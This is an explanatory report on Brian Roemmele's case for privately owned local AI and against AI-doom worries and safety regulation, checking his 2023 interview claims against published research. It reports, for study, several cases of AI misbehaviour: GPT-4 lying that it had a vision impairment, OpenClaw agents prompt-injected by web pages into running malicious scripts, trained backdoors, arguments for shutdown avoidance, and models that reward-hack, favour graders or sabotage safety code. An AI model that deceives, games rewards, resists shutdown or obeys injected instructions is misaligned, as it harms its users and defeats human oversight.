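# Brian Roemmele's case for open, personal AI and against AI doom and regulation

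## Who Brian Roemmele is, and how reliable the claims are

Brian Roemmele is an American technologist and commentator. He worked in the payments industry, then promoted voice as the way people would operate computers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has written and spoken mainly about artificial intelligence. He argues that people should own and run their AI systems instead of renting them from large companies.

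Roemmele started in payments. In a late-2016 interview, Future Commerce's *#VoiceFirst*, he said he had spent much of his life "inside of payments". His early audience came largely from the question-and-answer site Quora. By its own account, his podcast Around The Coin began there in 2013, when Mike Townsend messaged Roemmele and the banking consultant Faisal Khan and asked them to join a weekly show. For four years the three discussed payments news among themselves. A 2019 conference listing, Money20/20's *Around The Coin*, still names Roemmele as co-host, but the host is now Stephen Sargeant.

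By 2016 Roemmele's main subject was what he called "voice first" computing, in which people mainly talk to a machine and rely less on the keyboard and screen. He told Future Commerce that within ten years half of all interaction with computers would be by voice. He complained that Siri and Alexa could answer questions but not hold a conversation. He described an assistant that would learn its owner's habits and offer what the owner needed each morning without being asked. Ten years later, ordinary language has become a normal way to use a computer, as Roemmele predicted, but the chatbots that brought this about became popular as programs people type into. His own best-known contribution to using them is a kind of long typed instruction.

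Roemmele's magazine Multiplex, which covered voice, cryptocurrency and quantum computing, launched on 15 March 2017, according to Product Hunt's *Multiplex Magazine* (2017). In 2019 he gave a keynote at the Alexa Conference, an industry meeting on voice assistants. His widest exposure came in May 2023, when the psychologist Jordan Peterson interviewed him for about two hours on YouTube. This Week In Voice reported that the video had half a million views by 21 May. Peterson said he had been following Roemmele on Twitter, now X. Roemmele still shares much of his commentary there, in posts and in Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, so the written record is patchy.

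The outline of this career is well supported, because the podcast, the conference organiser and the interviewers each describe their own dealings with Roemmele. The grander descriptions have weaker support. A biography on the advice marketplace Clarity calls him "the consummate Renaissance man" and "a scientist, researcher, analyst, connector, thinker and doer". The guest notes for Voice First Health's podcast episode *The Last Interface with Brian Roemmele* repeat the same sentences, and Improve the News Foundation's *Brian Roemmele* repeats most of the list. Because two of these are copies, the three shouldn't count as independent sources. The writer of This Week In Voice, who organised the Alexa Conference and counts Roemmele as a friend, takes credit for the nickname "modern Thomas Edison". Voice First Health adds that Roemmele "is actually credited" with coining "voice first", but doesn't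 say by whom.

Roemmele's own account is more modest in places. In a second podcast interview, Future Commerce's *AI Should Empower Your Workforce, Not Replace Them*, recorded in 2023, he said "I have no degrees. I have no background." He was partly joking, since his point was that very large corporations hire him anyway, though he did not name any.

### The position in brief

Roemmele thinks the most useful AI will be a personal AI, a system that serves one person, holds that person's data and stays under that person's control. He wants it to run as a local model, on the owner's hardware, because he thinks keeping such intimate data on a company's servers would be "equivalent to invading your brain", as he told Peterson (unofficial transcript on Petersonsphere). He has designed such a device, the intelligence amplifier, on paper and in prototype. Its records could outlive the owner as a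 "wisdom keeper". He expects corporate and government AI to be more powerful than anyone's private system, and sees private systems as the defence against it. He thinks companies spoil their models by restricting what they will say, that legislators mostly worry about the wrong things, and that dystopian fears come largely from films. More recently he has proposed a formula, the Love Equation, as a basis for alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. He also wants AI trained on "high-protein data", his name for edited, mostly printed material from before the internet.

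A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions and follow instructions. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most models that people run on their own computers are open-weight, since they can only run a model there if someone has released it. In 2023 Roemmele pointed Peterson to an early example, GPT4All, a four-gigabyte file that ran without an internet connection, and called it limited but a taste of what was coming. Peterson said he had tried to install it and failed.

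### Super prompts

Roemmele's reputation as a practitioner rests on what he calls super prompts, long instructions that give a model a persona, a scene and rules. His standard example is a debate, which he composed aloud for Future Commerce. The user first creates a moderator, "Professor Johnson", an expert on debating at Yale. Two speakers, invented or historical, then take opposite sides of a question. Roemmele suggests Mao against Washington or Jefferson. The debate runs for 35 rounds, with a follow-up to each answer. The speakers must be respectful and avoid logical fallacies. If one commits a fallacy, the professor must name the fallacy and the speaker, who must accept the ruling. Each speaker defends a position to the end but must concede to facts and reason from the other side. When the model stops partway, as models of the time often did, the user types "continue".

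The version he described to Peterson had 30 rounds, after which the professor declared a winner and explained the verdict in about a thousand words. Roemmele said he had run it hundreds of times, perhaps a thousand. He also promoted a prompt meant to get past a model's restrictions.

There is a simple reason why such detail changes the output. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far. If c is the prompt and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

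P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The prompt appears in every factor. A bare question leaves many kinds of reply about equally likely, and the model tends toward a bland one. A prompt with a professor, two opponents and a rule about fallacies makes debate-like text far more likely at every step. So Roemmele was right when he told Peterson that simple questions get simple answers. But the model's weights stay the same, so the persona can't add knowledge, though it can draw out material the model would otherwise have left unused.

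Later experiments have mostly found that personas don't make answers more accurate. In *Playing Pretend* (December 2025), Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School gave six models graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law, with and without an instruction to act as an expert. Expert personas made no significant difference for five of the six models. Personas with little knowledge, such as a young child, tended to lower the scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) reported slightly more favorable results in *Principled Personas*. Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert personas usually helped or made no difference. But irrelevant details about the persona could lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage points, which is a problem for a method that recommends adding a lot of detail.

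Roemmele also believes that "power words" activate a model, and his prompts tell the model that a task is "vital". He challenged scientists to test this. Meincke and colleagues, also at Wharton, ran a similar test in August 2025, offering models tips and threatening them. Individual answers changed, sometimes a lot, but average accuracy hardly moved. This may explain why experienced prompters are so sure of their tricks, since anyone who tries a phrase on a few questions will see real changes and remember the good ones.

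*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems in which several copies of a model argue with each other. The debates often did no better than methods that need less computation, such as asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. There is less reason to expect Roemmele's version to help, because a single model writes both speakers and the judge in one continuous text, so the judge is likely to share a speaker's mistakes.

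The debate prompt can still be useful. It will probably give a person who knows one side of an argument a decent overview of the other, which the multiple-choice tests above do not measure. But Roemmele overstated what it does when he told Future Commerce that users are "now seeing the facts", free of rhetoric. Users see plausible arguments, some of them factual, and nothing in the prompt checks which ones are.

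### Criticism, and checks on the 2023 interviews

Published criticism of Roemmele by name is scarce, considering how many people follow him, and most of the objections on record are ones he repeats himself. He told Future Commerce that academics "pelted" him daily for saying that language models show creativity, and that AI engineers tell him "You're a charlatan. It's just math." He replies that the mathematics now describes human language, which carries the psychology of the people who made it. This is a fair defence of paying attention to wording, but it doesn't answer the complaint that particular claims are wrong, which can be settled only by checking those claims.

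The checks below were done for this report and don't come from a published critic. They compare Roemmele's statements in the two 2023 interviews with documents that were public at the time. They test how reliable he is about facts much more than whether people should own their AI.

Roemmele told Peterson that ChatGPT's makers had gathered "a couple of billion words", mostly from the internet. OpenAI has not published the figure for the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, but the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced their predecessor, GPT-3, reports training on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Roemmele's number is about a hundred times too small. It roughly matches the English Wikipedia portion alone, which was 3 billion tokens. He was closer on the size of the model, which he put at "well over 120 billion parameters". GPT-3 had 175 billion.

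A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can process at once. Roemmele told Future Commerce that the window was about 35 pages for GPT-3.5 and "maybe 300 pages, 400 pages" for GPT-4. The table converts OpenAI's published limits to pages, using OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word and assuming 500 words per page.

| Model | Published limit in tokens | Approximate pages | Roemmele's figure |
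|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard | 4,096 | 6 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5, long version (June 2023) | 16,384 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-4, standard | 8,192 | 12 | 300–400 |
| GPT-4, long version | 32,768 | 50 | 300–400 |

Even on the most generous reading, the GPT-4 figure is at least six times too high. Yet Roemmele himself told Peterson that GPT-4 could take about 38,000 tokens "in some cases", which is near the true limit, and that a token is about a word. Those numbers imply a limit of fewer than 80 pages.

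**Where refusals come from.** Peterson asked who was making ChatGPT say that it was only an AI model without opinions. Roemmele answered that a filter sat on top of the inputs and outputs, working much like a spelling checker, and that the behaviour "certainly wasn't in a hidden layer", meaning inside the model. This is mostly wrong, although OpenAI did run separate filters too. In the method described in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues, people write example answers and rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training adjusts the language model's own weights so that its outputs score well with the second model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes extra rewards for refusing harmful requests. Training a model to refuse or avoid certain outputs and actions is called safety training, a phrase Roemmele himself used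 with Future Commerce. The difference matters for his larger argument because someone who downloads an open-weight model also downloads its trained refusals, and running the model on their own computer does not remove them.

**Whether models can lie.** Roemmele said that a language model "really can't lie as it stands today", because it draws its inferences from the bulk of what humanity reads and writes. He was arguing that the statistics of so much human text keep the model honest, which is different from the philosophical argument that a model can't lie if lying requires an intention to deceive. Earlier in the same conversation, he had described models inventing academic papers and attributing them to real scientists. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had tested his reasoning almost directly, with 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.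 The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst because they were better at reproducing what people commonly say. It is also easy to find deception that looks deliberate. In a test described in OpenAI's March 2023 document on GPT-4's risks, a hired worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

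**Ingo Swann.** Remote viewing is the supposed ability to perceive distant places by psychic means, and US intelligence agencies paid for research on it from the 1970s to 1995. Roemmele told Peterson that Swann, one of its best-known practitioners, "had a nearly 100 accuracy". Swann's record falls far short of that. In a 1973 session at the Stanford Research Institute, he described Jupiter and mentioned a ring, which a spacecraft found in 1979. But he also described great mountain ranges, and Jupiter has no solid surface. In 1995 the American Institutes for Research reviewed the programme for the CIA with two outside experts. The statistician Jessica Utts thought the laboratory results showed a real but modest effect, while the psychologist Ray Hyman did not accept that they showed anything psychic. The institutes concluded that remote viewing had never produced intelligence that anyone could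 act on.

Roemmele wrote a prompt that had ChatGPT play Swann, and he asked it what was in a file drawer at a research station in Antarctica. He called the answer "incredible information", then guessed, surely correctly, that the model had got it from one or two stories about ancient structures under the ice.

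## The case for AI that people own and run themselves

Roemmele made this case most fully in the 2023 interview with Peterson, though in scattered pieces and with Peterson supplying some of the steps. It starts from the intelligence amplifier, which would record everything its owner reads, watches and hears from birth to death. Sensors would add heart-rate variability, the skin's electrical response, eye movements and perhaps brain waves, and a camera would capture fleeting facial expressions of the owner and the people nearby. The system would detect when the owner claims to love something but their physical responses suggest otherwise. Its record would reveal more about the owner than any partner could know, which is why Roemmele thinks that keeping it in the cloud amounts to invading the owner's mind. He believes it has to be local, private and encrypted.

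Finally, Roemmele agreed with Peterson's summary that everyone needs their own AI as protection against "the global AI". He conceded that corporate and government AI would very likely be more powerful, but said that "power is a relative term". He thinks a weaker system can make up for this if it teaches its owners, remembers what they forget and gives them advice in their ear. He saw no downside if the record stayed in a very protected environment.

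Much of this follows once such an intimate record exists, but it may be safest not to make one, an option the two men hardly discussed. An always-listening device would collect far more than someone gives away by asking a cloud chatbot an occasional question, so it has to be much more secure than the services it replaces just to leave its owner no worse off.

### How the device would work

Roemmele describes a language model as a reasoning engine, and a poor "knowledge engine" because it gets exact facts wrong. In his design the facts come from a separate store of personal data, a vector database. Software cuts the record into short passages, and a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the owner asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector q as well and compares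 it with the vector d of each passage:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

It then pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. This now-standard technique lets an owner erase a memory by deleting a passage, and Roemmele wants people to be able to edit their memories. He told Peterson that training a model on the personal text gives richer results, but it is much harder to remove one memory from a model's weights. Search, however, finds passages that resemble the question, so it will do badly when asked how someone's opinion of their father changed over forty years, because the answer might depend on thousands of passages.

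The text takes up very little space. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words. At six bytes per word, including the space, that is roughly 3 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. Roemmele was right when he told Peterson that most people's text would fit in less than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, which is about 300,000 times more than this estimate. High-definition video of every waking hour, at five megabits per second, would take up about one petabyte.

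Roemmele favours storing data in holographic crystal memory, which uses lasers to write inside a crystal. He says it has a half-life of 35,000 years. Its main appeal is durability, since a lifetime of text doesn't need so much capacity, but people can't yet buy it for a home device.

The model needs more room than the text. The memory for its weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers often compress, or quantize, each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB and one with 70 billion needs about 35 GB, plus some working space.

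Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published figures for his own machines in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), and they fit this rule. His laptop with a 24 GB graphics card runs a 35-billion-parameter model, which needs about 17.5 GB by this arithmetic. It can't run the 122-billion-parameter version, which needs about 61 GB, but two machines with 128 GB can.

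Speed is a second limit. In most designs, the computer must read every weight from memory to produce each token. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, put memory speed on Apple's chips at around 500 GB per second, so a 70-billion-parameter model with 35 GB of weights could produce at most about 14 tokens per second (500 ÷ 35). Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too annoying to use. His 35-billion-parameter model reaches 90 tokens per second on the gaming laptop because it uses only a small share of its weights for each token.

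### Save Wisdom, and what exists in 2026

Roemmele told Peterson that his device was a prototype and that he was "a guy in a garage" who needed funding. He gave no release date, and there has been no public sign of a finished product since.

He did release something much simpler, the Save Wisdom project, which is a list of 1,000 crowdsourced questions for people to answer aloud, over months or years, for themselves and their families. In *The Save Wisdom Project 1000 Questions*, Roemmele recommends a basic voice recorder, which often costs less than $50. He argues that people use a dedicated device more, that it never connects to the internet, and that spare memory cards let them spend hours on an answer. OSV, a firm that had him on its podcast, offered 100 recorders as prizes and had begun shipping them, according to its newsletter, *Wisdom Unleashed*.

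The recordings could later become part of a wisdom keeper, a private record of a person's memories and voice that others could talk with. A thousand five-minute answers would come to about 83 hours, or 750,000 words at normal talking speed. That is less than 0.2% of a lifetime's speech, but it probably includes a good part of what a grandchild would want to hear.

Roemmele said that talking to a complete wisdom keeper would be "indistinguishable" from talking to the person, because it would have all of the person's memories. I don't think that follows, because a model with someone's memories would still make up answers in that person's voice, and the family couldn't easily tell which answers were made up.

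Plain recordings don't have this problem, but they can become unreadable as the media they are stored on age. Roemmele himself expects this to happen to CD-ROMs after 25 years. Memory cards can also lose data when they sit unused for years, so a single card in a safe is a poor archive unless someone copies it from time to time.

Other people have built most of the parts of the intelligence amplifier. In *AI inversion* (2026), the economist Danny Quah explains how he runs an 8-billion-parameter model and a search model on a MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory. He uses them to ask questions about a collection of nearly 6,000 documents and links, and they suggest connections and blind spots. Saad-Falcon and Narayan's OpenJarvis is a free software kit for a personal AI that can read its owner's files, calendar and messages on the owner's devices. TwinMind, a phone app that Koetsier describes in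 *This personal AI is your ‘twin mind’*, comes closest to the device that listens all day. It transcribes what it hears and can keep the transcripts on the phone.

Many of these systems still rely on the cloud for difficult work. ProjectVRM, which promotes tools that give customers more control over their dealings with companies, says Peter Kaminski has worked with a team of personal AI assistants since spring 2026. Their memory stays on his machine, but their "thinking power" comes from the cloud. The cloud provider doesn't hold the whole record, but it receives whatever part a question requires, so the arrangement only partly meets Roemmele's standard.

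### Prediction, rewritten history and digital money

Roemmele told Peterson that people need protection from AI that could predict their actions. Drawing on Tor Nørretranders's book *The User Illusion*, he said that consciousness lags events by about half a second. He said a fast enough AI could use the gap to calculate a person's actions "like a chess game" and respond before the person was aware of them. He thought this would go beyond anything Orwell imagined.

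The half-second matters less than Roemmele suggests. A company that wants to predict what someone will buy next week has plenty of time, but it needs data. Much of that data comes from shops, card payments and phones, and a private AI at home doesn't stop companies from collecting it.

His second worry is that history will be lost or rewritten. He pointed to the library of Alexandria and the Arab scholars who preserved Greek learning, and said that people are "already editing things in real time". He wants everyone to hold their own knowledge and store some of it permanently on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. He admitted that large files are a problem. Bitcoin adds at most about 4 MB every ten minutes, so one lifetime's 3 GB of speech would take up the network's entire capacity for five days. A more practical method is to store only a short digital fingerprint of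 each file, which reveals later changes but doesn't preserve the file.

History is harder to rewrite when many people keep copies of the record, but a language model is the wrong place to store those copies because it paraphrases and makes things up. Buterin keeps about a terabyte of downloaded reference material for his model to search. This protects him better than relying on the model's own memory would, and he also reveals less about himself to search engines.

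Peterson warned early in the interview that if a government agency could track every purchase, much of a person's identity would become public property. Later, asked about the device's funding, Roemmele said that he leaned toward Bitcoin and ultimately saw it "wrapped up into a payment system". Peterson then brought up central bank digital currency, which is electronic money issued by a central bank. He expected it to be forced on people and said Bitcoin was the only alternative he could see. Bitcoin makes it harder for a government to block a payment or create more money, but it offers weak protection against tracking. Anyone can read its ledger, and once someone links an address to a person, they can follow that person's payments.

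### How far local models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how long downloadable models take to match the best closed ones. The table compares its results, including later ones from *Open-weight models*, with Saad-Falcon and Narayan's estimate.

| Source | What trails the best closed models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
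| Saad-Falcon and Narayan | Open-weight models on most personal tasks | May 2026 | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any size, overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on furniture-assembly photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure for how far open models trail closed ones understates the lag for home users, because the strongest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two of the best open models, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. But Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, who is optimistic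 about home hardware, expected it to be roughly 18 months before a model running on one gaming card could match the slightly older GLM 5.2. Adding the four-month lag puts the card's owner nearly two years behind the closed models on the hardest work. Epoch AI also warns that developers tend to tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in real use may be longer than its own figure.

For everyday questions the gap matters much less. Saad-Falcon and Narayan ran more than a million queries through over 20 local models. At least one model correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries, but reaching that figure would require always picking the right model for each question. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. They found that cloud models are still better for coding and tasks in a web browser.

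Buterin had a similar experience. His local model wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt but failed repeatedly on a harder piece of cryptographic code. He eventually gave that task to Claude, which got it right the first time. He considers local AI "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most.

Matching cloud AI at home is very expensive. *Conversations-32*, a newsletter essay, compares a $2,400-a-year subscription with about $250,000 of hardware. Over five years the hardware costs about 20 times as much, before electricity. That is one writer's estimate, though, and Quah's laptop shows that a modest system can cost nothing extra. Buterin suggests that friends who can't afford a good machine should share one, but then each of them has to trust whoever runs it.

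### Security at home

Keeping a record at home protects it from the company that would have stored it, but not necessarily from attackers. OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its owner's files and accounts, spread very quickly in early 2026, and Buterin collected what security researchers found. An OpenClaw agent could change its own standing instructions without asking anyone. When researchers at the firm HiddenLayer told their agent to summarise some web pages, one page caused it to download and run a malicious script. Some add-ons silently sent data to their authors, and about 15% of the add-ons one group had seen contained malicious instructions.

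Many people run OpenClaw with a cloud model, so these are failures of the software around the model. Moving the model onto the owner's computer would not have prevented them. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell commands from content.

Roemmele's design partly addresses this. Only separate agents would go online, and they would slip what they found "under the door" to the private system. But a web page passed along this way can still contain instructions, and the model that reads it has access to the whole record. If that model can then send an agent out with a new search, the search terms can reveal secrets from the record.

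Buterin closes more of these gaps. He runs his models in a sandbox, where they can access only the files he allows. A small program lets them read his email and messages and write to him freely, but he must approve each message to anyone else. He still warns readers not to assume the setup is secure, and few people would go to this much trouble.

The writer Gwern, who wants a similar personal "guardian angel" AI, thinks the security demands are so high that a startup is more likely to meet them than an open-source project. He runs such a startup, so he has an interest in this view, but the worry is reasonable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Even careful owners would be exposed to such attacks because they couldn't install the update yet.

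### Who makes the model

Quah writes that, because everything runs locally, any conclusion he draws "comes only from thoughts I had myself". That is true of the documents, but his model is a version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on an enormous amount of other people's text. That training shapes every connection the model suggests.

Buterin worries that developers could train backdoors into their models, meaning hidden behaviour that serves the developer when a trigger appears. Publishing the weights doesn't rule this out, because nobody can yet tell from the weights what a model was trained to do, and most developers don't publish the training data and code.

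Roemmele expects that consumer hardware will eventually let people build their own "mini models". People can already build small ones, but strong ones are a long way off. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A gaming card running nonstop at 200 trillion operations a second would need about 900 years to do that many.

Owners therefore depend on companies to keep releasing models. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, which is an advantage over a subscription, but the company may never release its next model for download. Alibaba publishes the Qwen model that Buterin uses, yet Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a company's servers.

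### The people who didn't agree to it

Roemmele told Peterson that the device would respect "social contracts of privacy" and not record other people. That seems hard to reconcile with taking in everything its owner hears, since about half the words in an ordinary conversation are someone else's. The camera that reads other people's expressions would go further by recording feelings they chose not to mention.

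TwinMind deletes the audio and can keep the transcripts on the phone, which protects the user but not the people they talk to. If a friend tells the user about an illness, a searchable transcript of that conversation remains on a device the friend doesn't control. In some US states, including California, recording a private conversation without everyone's consent can also be illegal. Save Wisdom largely avoids these problems because it involves one person who chooses to answer a question.

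### Does ownership protect against a stronger AI?

Whether a weak personal AI can protect its owner from a stronger AI depends on what the stronger one is trying to do. If the danger is a company reading its customers' diaries, a weak local model protects them as well as a strong one would, because the diaries never reach the company. Roemmele is right that relative power hardly matters in that case. A government that wants a diary would also have to go to its owner, instead of asking a company that holds millions of them.

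Prediction is harder to resist because an insurer can compare one customer with millions of others, while a private system has detailed records of only one person. Roemmele imagines people agreeing to share their records in a "hive mind". This would help with such comparisons, but people would lose some of the privacy that was the reason for having the device.

Scams and manipulation fall somewhere in between. The defender often has the easier job, since spotting a suspicious email takes less skill than running a fraud. Buterin's local model objected when he asked it to send a test email that looked like a scam. But an attacker can download the same open-weight model and test messages on it until one gets through. Buterin wants risky actions to require agreement from both the person and the model, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Roemmele's case most needs an experiment on whether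 a weaker personal AI can protect its owner from persuasion by a much stronger one, but neither he nor Peterson proposed such an experiment.

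## The case against AI doom and safety regulation

A personal AI can defend its owner only if it works for the owner, and Roemmele assumes it will. He thinks the danger comes from whoever controls an AI, so a system that one person controls should be safe for that person. People who fear an AI catastrophe think a system can also develop aims that nobody gave it.

### What Roemmele said in 2023

Roemmele's recorded views on safety come mainly from the two long interviews of 2023. Neither covers human extinction, any AI law by name, or the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though he may well have written about all three on X. In the interviews, only his remarks about dystopia hint at his view of extinction, and he could not have addressed the models and events of 2026.

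In the Petersonsphere transcript, Roemmele calls safety "the Orwellian term" that AI companies use when they control what goes into and comes out of their models. He told Future Commerce that people accept danger whenever they leave the house or drive a car, and that being challenged forces creativity in both AI and people. He thinks companies that train models not to say hurtful things also remove useful abilities.

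Roemmele also thought it was futile to try to control what language models say, and his response to regulation was "Good luck with that." He argued that nobody can do this fully, and he expected constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles, to fall short as well. In his view, a model can't recognise good without examples of bad. He said "the future is going to laugh at you" for stopping a model from repeating what is already public on the open web. He described the outputs as "just words coming out of a computer" and said people need to grow up.

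The point about good and bad is correct, but it is a weak objection to safety training because the rankings used to train InstructGPT already include bad answers.

Roemmele doesn't oppose every rule. Peterson called the legislative issue "a red herring". Roemmele said "some of it makes sense" and gave the example of a proposal to keep AI from being directly connected to nuclear weapons. He also agreed with Peterson's suggestion of a bill of digital rights, because he worries about people using AI to simulate someone's face or voice.

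Roemmele's optimism is qualified. He told Future Commerce that "every technologist has blood on their hands" and that people face real dangers, though mostly not the ones they talk about. He dismissed worries about misinformation, for which he prescribed discernment. The dystopias he described involve surveillance and central control. He told Peterson that other dystopian fears come mostly from "the fantasies within movies" and that humanity always eventually pulls itself out of its dark periods.

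His case is stronger without the films. Restrictions offer the public protection from a catastrophe that has never happened, but every restriction burdens honest users while determined users get around it. Restrictions also give the few companies and officials who write them power over what everyone else can ask. Governments do use such power. In 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP, a US government order forced the commercial suspension of two frontier models. A model on its owner's hard drive would have kept working.

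### The AI-doom argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, discussed the opposing argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The argument starts from the idea that developers grow an AI more than they craft it. They choose the data and a way to score the results, and training adjusts billions of numbers to improve the score, without anyone writing the system's aims into it.

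Training favors whatever drives produce good scores, but those drives can lead to different behavior afterwards. The usual comparison is evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who enjoy sugar and sex and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Soares expects a very capable AI to have "alien drives" of this kind. Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone if it pursued a goal that people were in the way of and was better than they were at getting what it pursued.

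The obvious reply is that someone could turn it off. This came up in June 2023, around the time of Roemmele's interviews, when the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy appeared on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). People who accept the AI-doom argument answer that a system with almost any aim has a reason to avoid being turned off. Suppose it can reach any of n outcomes if it stays on, and only one if someone shuts it down. If its aims rank these n + 1 outcomes in random order, then

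P(shutdown ranks first) = 1 / (n + 1)

With 99 other outcomes, the formula gives 1%. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The weak point is the assumption that the order is random. Developers try to train models to accept correction, and if they succeed, the formula doesn't apply. So the argument depends heavily on how well training shapes a model's aims.

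Peterson raised the central idea in his interview with Roemmele when he said that a system driven only to answer questions might, in principle, threaten someone with death to get an answer. But he moved on to invented citations almost immediately, Roemmele responded by talking about prompting, and neither man returned to the idea.

Roemmele accepts two of the argument's premises. He told Peterson that nobody really understands what happens inside these models, and he told Future Commerce that nobody can fully control them. He rejects the conclusion because he thinks the models only produce words. That was a reasonable view of a chatbot in 2023, but software such as OpenClaw now runs some of a model's words as commands on people's own computers, which can delete files or send money.

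The remark about films is weaker. An idea can appear in films and still be true, so the professor in Roemmele's debate prompt would have to call the remark a fallacy. Some of the people who fear AI doom have also built AI systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about it. That is a fair criticism of his post, but it doesn't make the warning less likely to be true. Humanity's record of recovery is also weak evidence against the warning, because we could only observe a record in which humanity survived.

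Ownership doesn't change any step of the argument. A person who downloads a model gets whatever aims its training produced, and in Roemmele's design that model would also read the owner's whole life. Wide ownership could even add a risk. If N people each hold a system that could cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of letting that happen, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

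1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For 10,000 holders with a one-in-10,000 chance each, this comes to 63%. No home system is that dangerous today, so for now the formula only explains why these people worry about open release. Roemmele could reply that thousands of different systems would keep one another in check, whereas a single central system would have no rival. This is a good reply if the systems are different, but most people who run local models use copies of a few popular ones, which would tend to fail in the same way.

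### Does misbehaviour come from the restrictions?

Roemmele told Future Commerce that a model without filters responds in "a very plain, logical sense", and that OpenAI's models became less useful as the company made them more generic. If the unrestricted model is the honest one, an owner could fix most problems by removing the restrictions, though Roemmele didn't say outright that restrictions cause misbehaviour.

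There is some evidence that safety training has drawbacks. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the model got worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right during the final stages of training, which included safety training. But its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams hardly changed, going from 73.7% before those stages to 74.0% after. So Roemmele was right about needless refusals, at least in some models, but GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost much ability.

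The more important test is whether a model can pick up unwanted aims when nobody has restricted it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for one such aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour a grader scores highly. The model might learn to do the tasks well or to seek high scores from the grader, and both usually lead to the same behaviour.

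The researchers separated them using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader favored.

Safety training can't explain this result, because the model had none. The model developed a preference its developers hadn't chosen, which is what we would expect if Soares's argument is right. But a preference for the grader is much less than a plan to take over, and the result comes from one run of one model, with beliefs that the researchers planted.

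*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, partly supports Roemmele. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code for safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. So treating an act as forbidden can make a model's wider behaviour worse, even though the rewards caused the cheating itself.

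Developers could settle much of this by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they receive safety training. Outside researchers would then give each pair long tasks in which nobody appears to be watching. If only the safety-trained models deceived people or chased rewards, Roemmele's side would have a strong case.

### Open models and misuse

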